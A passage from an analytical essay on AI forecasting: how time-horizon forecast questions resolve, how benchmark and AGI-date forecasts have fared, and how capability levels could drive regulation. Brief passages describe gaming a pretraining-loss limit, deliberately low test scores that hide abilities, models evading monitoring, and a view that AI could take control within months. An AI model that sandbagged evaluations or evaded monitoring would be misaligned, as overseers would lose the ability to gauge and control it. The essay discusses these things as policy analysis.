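5. If there is no "yes", the question is void, and nobody's forecast is scored, in two cases: METR has published no TH2 horizon for any model released in 2027, or the only estimates of 100 hours or more are ones it calls unreliable. Otherwise the answer is "no".

The next table applies both versions to invented results based on what has already happened to METR's series. Each row assumes no other model has reached 100 hours.

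| Event | Original: case for "yes" | Original: case for "no" | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model gets 120 hours on TH2 and 80 on a later suite | It passed on the suite in use when people made their forecasts | The later suite is better | Yes |
| METR publishes 110 hours in May and corrects it to 88 in September | The number was over 100 at the deadline | The number was wrong | No |
| METR publishes 120 hours but calls it unreliable | It is over 100 | METR doesn't trust it | Void |
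| A model released in June gets its score of 120 hours in August | The model existed in time | The measurement didn't | Yes |
| METR measures other 2027 models but not the best one | Other tests suggest that the best one would pass | It has no horizon | No |
| A model gets 11, 71 or 270 hours, depending on the treatment of cheating | 270 is over 100 | 11 and 71 are not | No |
| A model gets 110 hours, with an interval of 50 to 600 | The best estimate is over 100 | The true value could easily be 60 | Yes |
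| METR abandons TH2 before measuring any 2027 model | Other evidence suggests that AI has passed 100 hours | Nobody has measured it | Void |

A cautious forecaster might prefer to require the whole confidence interval, rather than just the point estimate, to be above 100 hours. Claude Opus 4.6's estimate of 12 hours was about 2.3 times the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours. If the same ratio held, a model would need an estimate of about 226 hours to qualify, which would take four months longer to reach at the latest doubling time.

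The rewritten question is also narrower than the original, because it covers only what METR will have published. The answer can be "no" because METR was short of staff or a developer delayed a release. Publication can also depend on the developer's consent. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report on GPT-5.6 Sol, although METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result. The narrower question still seems worth accepting, because forecasters can at least estimate how often METR skips a model, but not how a stranger will interpret a vague question.

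A suite is most likely to become unreliable when AI improves quickly, so the voided questions will tend to be the ones that people who expected fast progress got right, and their records will look worse than they should. Counting those questions as "no" would hurt their records even more, and counting them as "yes" would rely on an estimate that METR itself doesn't trust. A partial remedy is to ask a second question alongside the first: "Will METR say by December 31, 2027, that TH2 can't reliably measure horizons of 100 hours?" A forecaster who expected AI to outgrow the suite could then get credit for it.

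## Whether graded forecasts have been more accurate than AGI dates

To compare the accuracy of graded forecasts and AGI dates fairly, the same people would have to make both kinds of forecast over the same period. Otherwise, a difference in accuracy might come from the forecasters or the period. Both kinds of question would also have to resolve. No such comparison exists. Neither of Metaculus's two AGI questions is known to have resolved, and many experts' dates are still decades away.

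A 2022 tournament comes closest to a direct comparison because its participants forecast both benchmark scores and AGI, but the AGI question stays open until 2030. For now, researchers can check many graded forecasts against results, but they can mostly see only how people have revised their AGI dates.

### Converting errors in level into errors in time

A time horizon forecast misses by some number of hours and an AGI date by some number of years, so comparing them takes a common unit. If a forecast horizon is wrong by a factor k, it is wrong by log₂(k) doublings:

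Error in time = doubling time × log₂(k)

Suppose someone predicts a 10-hour horizon and METR measures 40 hours. Then k is 4, which is two doublings. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, AI reached the predicted level about seven months early. At the older doubling time of seven months, it would have reached that level 14 months early.

This conversion makes errors in horizon forecasts look small. At the faster rate, a forecast that is wrong by a factor of ten is only a year off. Converting the other way, an AGI date that is wrong by ten years corresponds to 33 doublings, or a factor of about ten billion.

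An example from 2025 suggests that the formula works fairly well. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, so the fast scenario was too high by a factor of 3.5, or 1.8 doublings. At Greenblatt's estimate of about 135 days per doubling that year, the scenario was eight months too early. Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours, came out six months after GPT-5.

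Small misses are weak evidence that a forecast was wrong, because the measurements are uncertain. ErnestScribbler thought the human times could be off by enough to equal about four months of progress, so a forecast that seems to miss by three months may be correct.

### Benchmark forecasts from 2021 and 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, published forecasts he had commissioned from forecasters on the prediction site Hypermind. The forecasts covered the best scores on four benchmarks in each of the next four years. Steinhardt graded the first year's in July 2022.

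| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something-Something v2 (recognizing actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (recognizing images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters did not expect a score of about 52% on MATH until June 2025, so that forecast was nearly three years too late. The other three forecasts were much closer, and progress on altered images was slower than forecast.

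The 2022 tournament, called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October and brought together 169 people. Some were experts in the subjects covered, and others were "superforecasters", who have a proven record of accurate forecasting. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports the results. The table shows the probabilities that each group gave to what AI actually achieved, using figures from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

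| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If each row counts as a yes-or-no question, the average Brier score is 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts, both far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. Skilled forecasters did this badly even though these were graded questions with clear criteria and short deadlines. Steinhardt's grading came out during the tournament, so evidence that people were underestimating progress on MATH was already public.

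Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups were more accurate than educated members of the public, but less accurate than or only as accurate as two simple rules, assuming no change and assuming that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but not enough to beat the second rule.

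### Forecasts for 2025

By 2025, at least the people who answered AI Digest's survey had become better at predicting benchmarks. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, 421 people took part between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. OpenAI announced its o3 model during those weeks, so some respondents knew more than others. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* links the survey to the view that automated AI research will lead to a surge in capabilities. The respondents were probably not a cross-section of experts.

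AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public attention to AI. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software problems, respondents expected a best score of 88% by the end of the year, and the actual best was 81%. They underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. Todd's figure of 4.7-fold growth that year means revenue doubled every 5.4 months, so it reached the forecast level about five months early.

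*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) made much more detailed predictions, describing month by month how AI might progress from 2025 to superintelligence at the end of 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, more data had raised the estimate to about 75%.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
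|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, from a starting point of 72% | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon for coding | A central trajectory from the authors' model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |

The scenario, published in April 2025, has AI fully automating coding around the start of 2027, 21 months later. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that would take 32 months, until late 2027, and superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029 instead of at the end of 2027. At 75%, the dates would be August 2027 and December 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected further delay because they thought growth in computing power and staff would slow.

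Like the AGI scores, the overall grade depends on how its parts are combined. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions in the same February data gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though they consider this a worse indicator. They were also grading their own work. The scenario's most likely year for AGI was 2027, but its authors' median dates were later, so a pace below 100% doesn't show that those medians were too early.

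The time horizon result is the most disputed. The graph that accompanied the scenario contained an error, and measured progress was only 0.66 times as fast as the graph showed. Naam instead used the tasks that AI companies give their own agents. On those tasks, the scenario's horizon at 80% success was 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's. A factor of 111 is 6.8 doublings, or two years of progress at the latest rate. If company researchers work 5 to 18 times as fast as METR's contractors, as the maintainers of METR's own software did, the gap shrinks to between 9 and 16 months. The forecast was either almost exactly right or wrong by 9 months to two years, depending on which tasks are used to measure progress.

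Grades like these can also change quickly. In February Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that AI was speeding up software research less than the scenario had predicted. After METR's assessment of Anthropic in November, Lifland and colleagues put the speedup five months ahead of the scenario.

### Forecasts for the end of 2026

Several groups forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of 2026. These forecasts can be graded provisionally against METR's latest result, which was about a work week for GPT-6 Astra, according to Faisal.

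| Forecast | Median | Compared with 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| METR's staff, around the end of 2025 | About 22 hours | 3.1 months too slow |
| Cotra, January 14 | 24 hours | 2.7 months too slow |
| Traders on Manifold, February 1 | About 20 hours | 3.5 months too slow |
| Cotra, March 5 | More than 100 hours | At least 4.8 months too fast |

When the staff were polled, the best published horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes. Twelve people gave an average probability of 68% that the horizon would pass 16 hours, and ten gave an average of 29% that it would pass 32 hours. The table's median is interpolated between these answers. The staff also put the chance that METR would report a comparable figure at only about 60%. The horizon appears to have passed both thresholds, although METR measured GPT-6 Astra on a new suite.

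Traders in Manifold's market *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* gave a 53% chance of a time horizon above 20 hours and a 14% chance of one above 40 hours.

In January, extending METR's long-run trend gave a time horizon of slightly less than 20 hours by December. Cotra raised her median to 24 hours because recent progress looked faster. Extending the four-month doubling time from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would have given about 47 hours. The forecast depended most on which of the two trends in METR's data was extended.

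Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 had completed 14 of the suite's 19 longest software tasks at least once. On March 5 Cotra called her forecasts "much too conservative" and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by December, if METR could measure it. That guess may turn out to be an overcorrection, but at the latest rate a model released in December would have a horizon of about 70 hours. A result that high would add about three months to the errors of the three slow forecasts and reduce the error of the March guess to no more than two months.

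Cotra's January forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index has been much more accurate than her forecast for the same year on the other scale, where her median was clearly too low. Her median for the top index score at the end of the year was 169. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 166, and at the usual 14 points a year the leading score would be between 169 and 170 by the end of December.

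The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks its members for both graded forecasts and AGI dates. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public. In the round from April 20 to May 11, 2026, panelists forecast what the longest 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

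Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means one doubling every seven months. The experts' forecast therefore matched METR's old trend, even though METR's data had begun to show a faster one months earlier. This short-term forecast was also hard to reconcile with the longer-term ones. At one doubling every seven months, the 80% horizon would reach eight hours in September 2027, but the median expert expected that in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2028. If GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is between four and eight hours, as the ratios for earlier models suggest, AI's 80% horizon may already be close to eight hours.

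The same panelists gave AGI a median date of 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters). The question resolves when more than half of LEAP's panelists agree that AGI exists. Both dates assume that this happens before 2100, which each group gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the experts' median would be roughly 2057. LEAP may eventually allow a fair comparison between graded forecasts and AGI dates, but if the panelists are right about AGI, that will take decades.

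A graded forecast can also be wrong by years. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured models' time horizons when they answer without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, its median forecast was that this horizon could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the model's horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because the test is close to saturation, but models may have reached the 30-minute level more than three years early.

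### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace and colleagues have asked AI researchers since 2016 about two thresholds resembling AGI, as well as a list of individual tasks. They reported the first survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and the one from 2023 in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). These are the years by which respondents collectively gave each threshold a 50% chance:

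| Survey | Respondents | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Despite six years of progress, including the arrival of large language models, the first date moved by one year and the second moved 26 years later. Then, in a single year that included the release of ChatGPT, the dates moved 13 and 48 years earlier. For the 32 tasks that Grace and colleagues asked about in both 2022 and 2023, the average date moved only about one year. Task dates were much more stable, partly because most of them were much nearer to begin with.

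Wording has a large effect on these dates. Respondents gave a later date for full automation of labor than for machines outperforming people at every task, even though occupations consist of tasks and such machines should be able to do every occupation. Respondents to both questions were told to consider what is feasible, not what people adopt, so Sarma and colleagues' suggestion that deployment explains part of the gap is doubtful. Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents for the chance of success by given years and others for the year in which the chance would reach a given level. The first group's answers implied later dates.

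PatrickL, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, graded the 2016 task forecasts in early 2023. The median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, slightly better than giving every task a 50% chance. Lengthening all the forecast times by a factor of 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26, and shortening them by the same factor would have worsened it to 0.29. The researchers' near-term forecasts were therefore not consistently too early or too late.

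Their longer-range forecasts look much worse. They expected AI to write good high-school history essays around 2026, which it could do by about 2023. They expected robots to fold laundry as fast as a shop employee by about 2022, which didn't happen. They expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard undergraduate mathematics exam, around 2050. In November 2025, DeepSeek reported that its mathematics model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student scored 90. That forecast was wrong by about 25 years, even though it concerned one clearly defined task.

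### How Metaculus's AGI dates moved

Metaculus's two questions have kept the same tests since 2020, so changes in the estimates reflect changes in forecasters' views rather than in the definitions. In 2020, forecasters expected general AI in roughly 50 years. By early 2025 they expected it in about five or six years, and in March 2026 their estimate was September 2032. The estimate for weakly general AI moved from the early 2040s to the late 2020s during the first half of 2022, as companies released a series of strong models. It then changed little, and was October 2027 as of October 2025.

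Good forecasters revise their forecasts in response to new evidence, but nobody should be able to predict which way the next revision will go. A forecaster who expects to give an earlier date next year should give it now. Between 2020 and 2025, the general AI estimate moved earlier by an average of about eight years per year, which suggests the crowd was slow to react.

The estimates from 2020 and 2025 were about 40 years apart, so at least one of them must be wrong by about 20 years or more. No horizon forecast for 2026 was off by nearly that much, but those forecasts were made only about a year ahead.

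### Better forecasts or easier questions?

Supporters of graded forecasts say that quick feedback makes people better forecasters. Skeptics reply that graded forecasts look accurate only because predicting where a measured trend will be next year is easier than predicting when AI will match people at nearly everything.

A raw accuracy score can't settle this, because it also depends on how hard the questions are. Suppose a forecaster has an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.08 on easy questions where extending the trend would have scored 0.06, and 0.20 on harder questions where the best simple rule would have scored 0.25. The forecaster scored better on the easy questions but improved on the simple method only on the hard ones. In the 2022 tournament, individuals failed to beat the trend on the short-run questions. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the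 questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

Comparing each error with how far ahead people were forecasting also supports the skeptics.

| Forecast | Expected wait | Actual wait | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| About half marks on MATH (2021) | 46 months | 10 months | 4.6 |
| Good high-school history essays (2016) | 10 years | 7 years | 1.4 |
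| Matching the best Putnam entrants (2016) | 34 years | 9.5 years | 3.6 |
| A 24-hour time horizon (Cotra, January 2026) | 11.5 months | About 5 months | 2.3 |

Cotra's forecast missed by months and the Putnam forecast by decades, but both overestimated the wait by a factor of two to four. Four examples can't prove much, and the table leaves out everything that hasn't happened yet, including tasks that people expected too soon. Still, the examples suggest that graded forecasts have small errors mainly because they cover short periods.

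The feedback still has some value despite the skeptics' argument, because a one-year horizon forecast can miss in either direction, unlike a one-year forecast about AGI. Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research that progress in 2025 was slower than the fast scenario he had taken seriously, but that by early 2026 three models in a row had exceeded his expectations. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time when new measurements came in.

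Feedback helps only if forecasters use it, and LEAP's experts apparently kept to a seven-month trend when newer data were available. Graded forecasts can also take years to check. For example, LEAP asks how important AI will be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which puts credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. The experts' average answer rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, but no one will know for 14 years whether the new answer is more accurate.

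There is also little evidence that skill at short-run questions carries over to long-run ones. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. The long-term questions were about catastrophes rather than AGI dates, so the result is only suggestive, but it doesn't support placing more trust in the AGI dates of people who predict next year's benchmarks well.

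The tournament's AGI question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, superforecasters, who were also worse at predicting AI benchmarks, will have the worse Brier score, 0.98 to the experts' 0.83. If he doesn't, superforecasters will have the better score, but both groups will score below 0.01.

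## What decision-makers can do with levels and with dates

How useful levels and dates are depends on the decision. If a government would set the same budget whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2045, even a perfectly accurate date would not help it choose one.

### When a developer must add safeguards

AI companies have mostly tied decisions about deploying and developing models to levels. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers' safety frameworks specify in advance which capabilities would make a model intolerably dangerous without sufficient safeguards. Developers then test their models, and the results affect whether they deploy a model or keep developing it. The thresholds have no dates, so a developer owes the same safeguards whether its model reaches one next month or in ten years.

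In February 2026, Anthropic's framework sorted models into AI Safety Levels. Level 3 was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It required stronger protection against theft of the model and its use for such weapons. The next weapons threshold was for models that could help the weapons programs of moderately resourced states. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 under level 3. It had first used that level in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the level 3 threshold.

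It is hard to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum describes one method, in which novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with access to the model and some without. Suppose 10 of 50 novices succeed without the model and 19 of 50 succeed with it. The model seems to add 18 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 35. Neither end of that range settles whether the help is "significant". *Claude Opus 4.6 system card part 2 frontier alignment* supports the decision to release Claude Opus 4.6 under level 3, but warns that Anthropic's process is breaking down and may not give the right answer for later models.

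Dates are useful when safeguards take a long time to build. Suppose a developer needs nine months to build the secure computing cluster that the next threshold requires. Its forecasters give a 10% chance that one of its models will cross the threshold within six months, and a 50% chance within 15. If the developer does nothing until a model crosses, it must shelve that model for nine months or break its own rule. If it plans around the median, it can wait six months to start, but then has a 50% chance of finishing late. Even if it starts today, it has about a 23% chance of finishing late, assuming the probability rises evenly between the two dates. The developer needs a forecast of when its own models will reach this particular level, and the early part of the distribution matters more than the median.

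### When a government should prepare for job losses

Amodei has predicted that AI could replace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, according to Longport, an investment platform. This forecast gives dates for job losses in a specific group of workers rather than for AGI. A government can compare those dates with the time it needs to respond. If passing a law and setting up a retraining program takes two years, the program would be a year late in Amodei's fastest case and three years early in his slowest.

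A date for AGI is much less helpful for anticipating job losses than measures of particular abilities, because many jobs could disappear before AI matches people at everything and others could survive long afterwards. These measures at least suggest which work to examine first. The OECD's ratings point to administrative work, and the projection by Mertens and colleagues gives rough dates for text-based tasks. But neither predicts layoffs, since firms may take years to reorganize their work around AI.

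A government can also act on what has already happened. The US Extended Benefits program lengthens unemployment payments in states where unemployment is high enough, so nobody has to forecast the recession. A similar rule could fund retraining for workers in any occupation where unemployment had risen two percentage points more than the national rate. That would avoid arguments about what AI can do, but people would lose their jobs before the money arrived. Retraining also takes time to organize, and colleges need years to change what they teach. A government has to rely on forecasts for those preparations, preferably forecasts for particular occupations.

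### When a regulator should slow the next model

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) calls for AI capabilities to improve more slowly so that safety work can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines possible legislation, part of which aims to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement.

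Amodei thinks AI's role in improving AI is a matter of degree, since companies have long used models for mundane jobs such as writing code that filters data. To set a limit, he proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after the arrival of a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities", during which nobody could use the model to make future frontier models more capable. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes another part of the outline, which would block the training or deployment of models at certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

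Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on improving capabilities. Safety and security research is exempt. Amodei, quoted in *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026), says that even this delay prevents the tightest loop, in which a new model immediately starts improving the next one. Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest.

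Anthropic's wait requires only a ranking of models, because any model better than all earlier ones triggers it. Even a ranking can be ambiguous, as when one model leads in mathematics and another in software. The proposed law also has to define "significantly", which requires a scale with equal intervals. Lewis argues that no such scale exists for AI capability. If so, a legislature could still write a number into the law, but the same number might represent a large advance in one year and a small one in another.

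Suppose the law set the margin at five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A developer could train a series of models that each scored four points higher than the last and never have to wait. Comparing each new model with the last one that completed a waiting period would close this loophole. Measurement error would still be a problem, because the uncertainty in a single model's score can be larger than five points.

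Even a well-measured wait might not achieve much. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from a model that Anthropic can't stop. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days. On the same assumption, the proposed law would add 360 to 540 days, and Häggström criticizes Amodei for being willing to adopt the longer wait only if competitors do too. These figures are upper limits on the delay, because people and older models can keep improving AI while the newest model waits.

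A regulator also has to decide who does the measuring. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. An outside evaluator with access to the company only partly solves this problem if the company can redact the evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment.

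### A limit based on pretraining loss

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and that they not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone.

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen:

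Loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

Perplexity = e^loss

If a model always gives the correct token a probability of 50%, its loss is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Better models have lower loss. Unlike a benchmark with a fixed number of questions, loss remains informative once models can answer every question.

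OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on a fixed set of data from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. A regulatory limit set 0.03 below the current loss would have taken 16 months to reach at the old rate, but would take just over two months at the new one. Regulators who use levels rather than dates therefore still need to know how fast developers are approaching the limit.

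Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but describes three drawbacks of using it as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), an article Claude wrote for a Japanese news site, summarizes the drawbacks. Loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Developers can change the measured loss by altering how they train or test a model. A limit on loss would also push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

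The article also gives figures for several OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also contrasts GPT-4o with o3 and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

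*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, by three members of the AI Futures Project (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), adds a simple example of gaming. A company could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so the first Z in the test would make its loss infinite. An auditor would notice that, but might miss a subtler trick.

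Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep discovering better algorithms while the limit held. If a government then relaxed the limit, or a company broke it, capabilities could quickly catch up with the old trend. They still support the proposal as a first step, because it would gain time and later versions could close the gaps. They would support it much more strongly if it also restricted this buildup of unused algorithms.

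Decision-makers can also limit the inputs to AI development instead of its outputs. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes rules on how companies allocate their computing power. Such rules don't require a scale of capability, because inspectors can count chips and hours. But a company could quickly move its chips back to capabilities research once the rules ended.

According to oaoage, Kaplan would instead track several things together, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This seems better than relying on loss alone, but a regulator would need a rule for combining the measures. If crossing the limit on any one of three measures triggered a delay, low scores on two couldn't offset a high score on the third, but there would be more false alarms. If each measure had an independent 5% chance of triggering a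 delay by mistake, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 14%.

### The case for dates

Many institutions have to plan around dates. An agency that wants 50 specialists checking AI companies' measurements in 2028 has to request the money well before then. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. If a law takes two years to pass, even a rule based on capability levels will be ready in time only if legislators start early, based on a forecast of when AI will reach those levels.

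Planning by date also requires a probability. Anthropic has predicted extremely powerful AI by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out that Anthropic didn't make clear how likely it thought this was. A 60% chance would justify a much larger emergency budget than a 10% chance.

The strongest argument for dates is that one threshold may matter more than all the others. If AI takes over AI research, progress on every other scale may speed up, so decision-makers might reasonably plan everything around that date. The AI Futures Project defines its milestones partly for this reason. Mowshowitz reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take control within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. For someone who agrees with Christiano, the levels AI will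 reach in the 2030s hardly matter for what governments should do now.

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan deny that AGI is a threshold of this kind and argue that reaching it would have no sudden effect. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose explosion was unmistakable and had immediate consequences. People might not even agree that AGI had arrived. Its economic effects would depend on companies building products and reorganizing work, which could take decades. The risks would depend on how much power people gave AI systems, not just on what the systems could do. They conclude that an announcement of AGI would give businesses and governments no basis for deciding what to do.

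This argument is convincing for most of the economy but weaker for AI research, because an AI company can use a new model internally as soon as training ends, without waiting for customers to adopt it. Even there, the effects seem to begin before any threshold is reached. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic reports that AI systems have begun to automate more of the process of building themselves, and proposes tracking the share of AI research and development that AI performs. A regulator watching only for full automation would miss a gradual rise in that share.

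Gradual progress could still end in a sharp change, because the tasks left to people limit how much automation can speed up research. The date when AI can do nearly all research tasks could therefore matter far more than the date when it can do half, even if nothing dramatic happens that day. Dates for this threshold seem worth forecasting in a way that dates for AGI in general do not.

### The cost to the public

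"AGI by 2030" is vague, but people can remember it and argue about it. A 50% time horizon takes several paragraphs to explain, and readers can easily draw absurd conclusions from it. For example, Lewis points out that if capability rose in proportion to the horizon in hours, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress combined.

Having many scales also makes it easier to pick a convenient one. People could cite GPT-4.5's lower loss to show that progress had continued, or its capability score, which was lower than o3's, to show that progress had stalled. People can also choose which part of a trend to extend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considers what would happen if horizons doubled every month after Claude Mythos Preview. Starting from an estimated 87 hours, they would pass 11,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time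 work, by the end of 2026. METR's latest horizon figure is about 40 hours. The writer didn't think monthly doubling was likely, but a headline could easily omit that.

A company can also quote dates selectively, by publicizing the forecast of its most optimistic employee. But nobody has to comply with a date, whereas a company has a reason to score badly if its score determines whether it may train its next model. Evaluators have mostly worried about the opposite problem, that models do better on tests than in practice. To catch hidden abilities, Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data and give models extra training to bring those abilities out. Without such checks, if a published trend flattened just below a legal limit, readers couldn't tell whether AI had stopped improving or developers had learned to keep their scores down.
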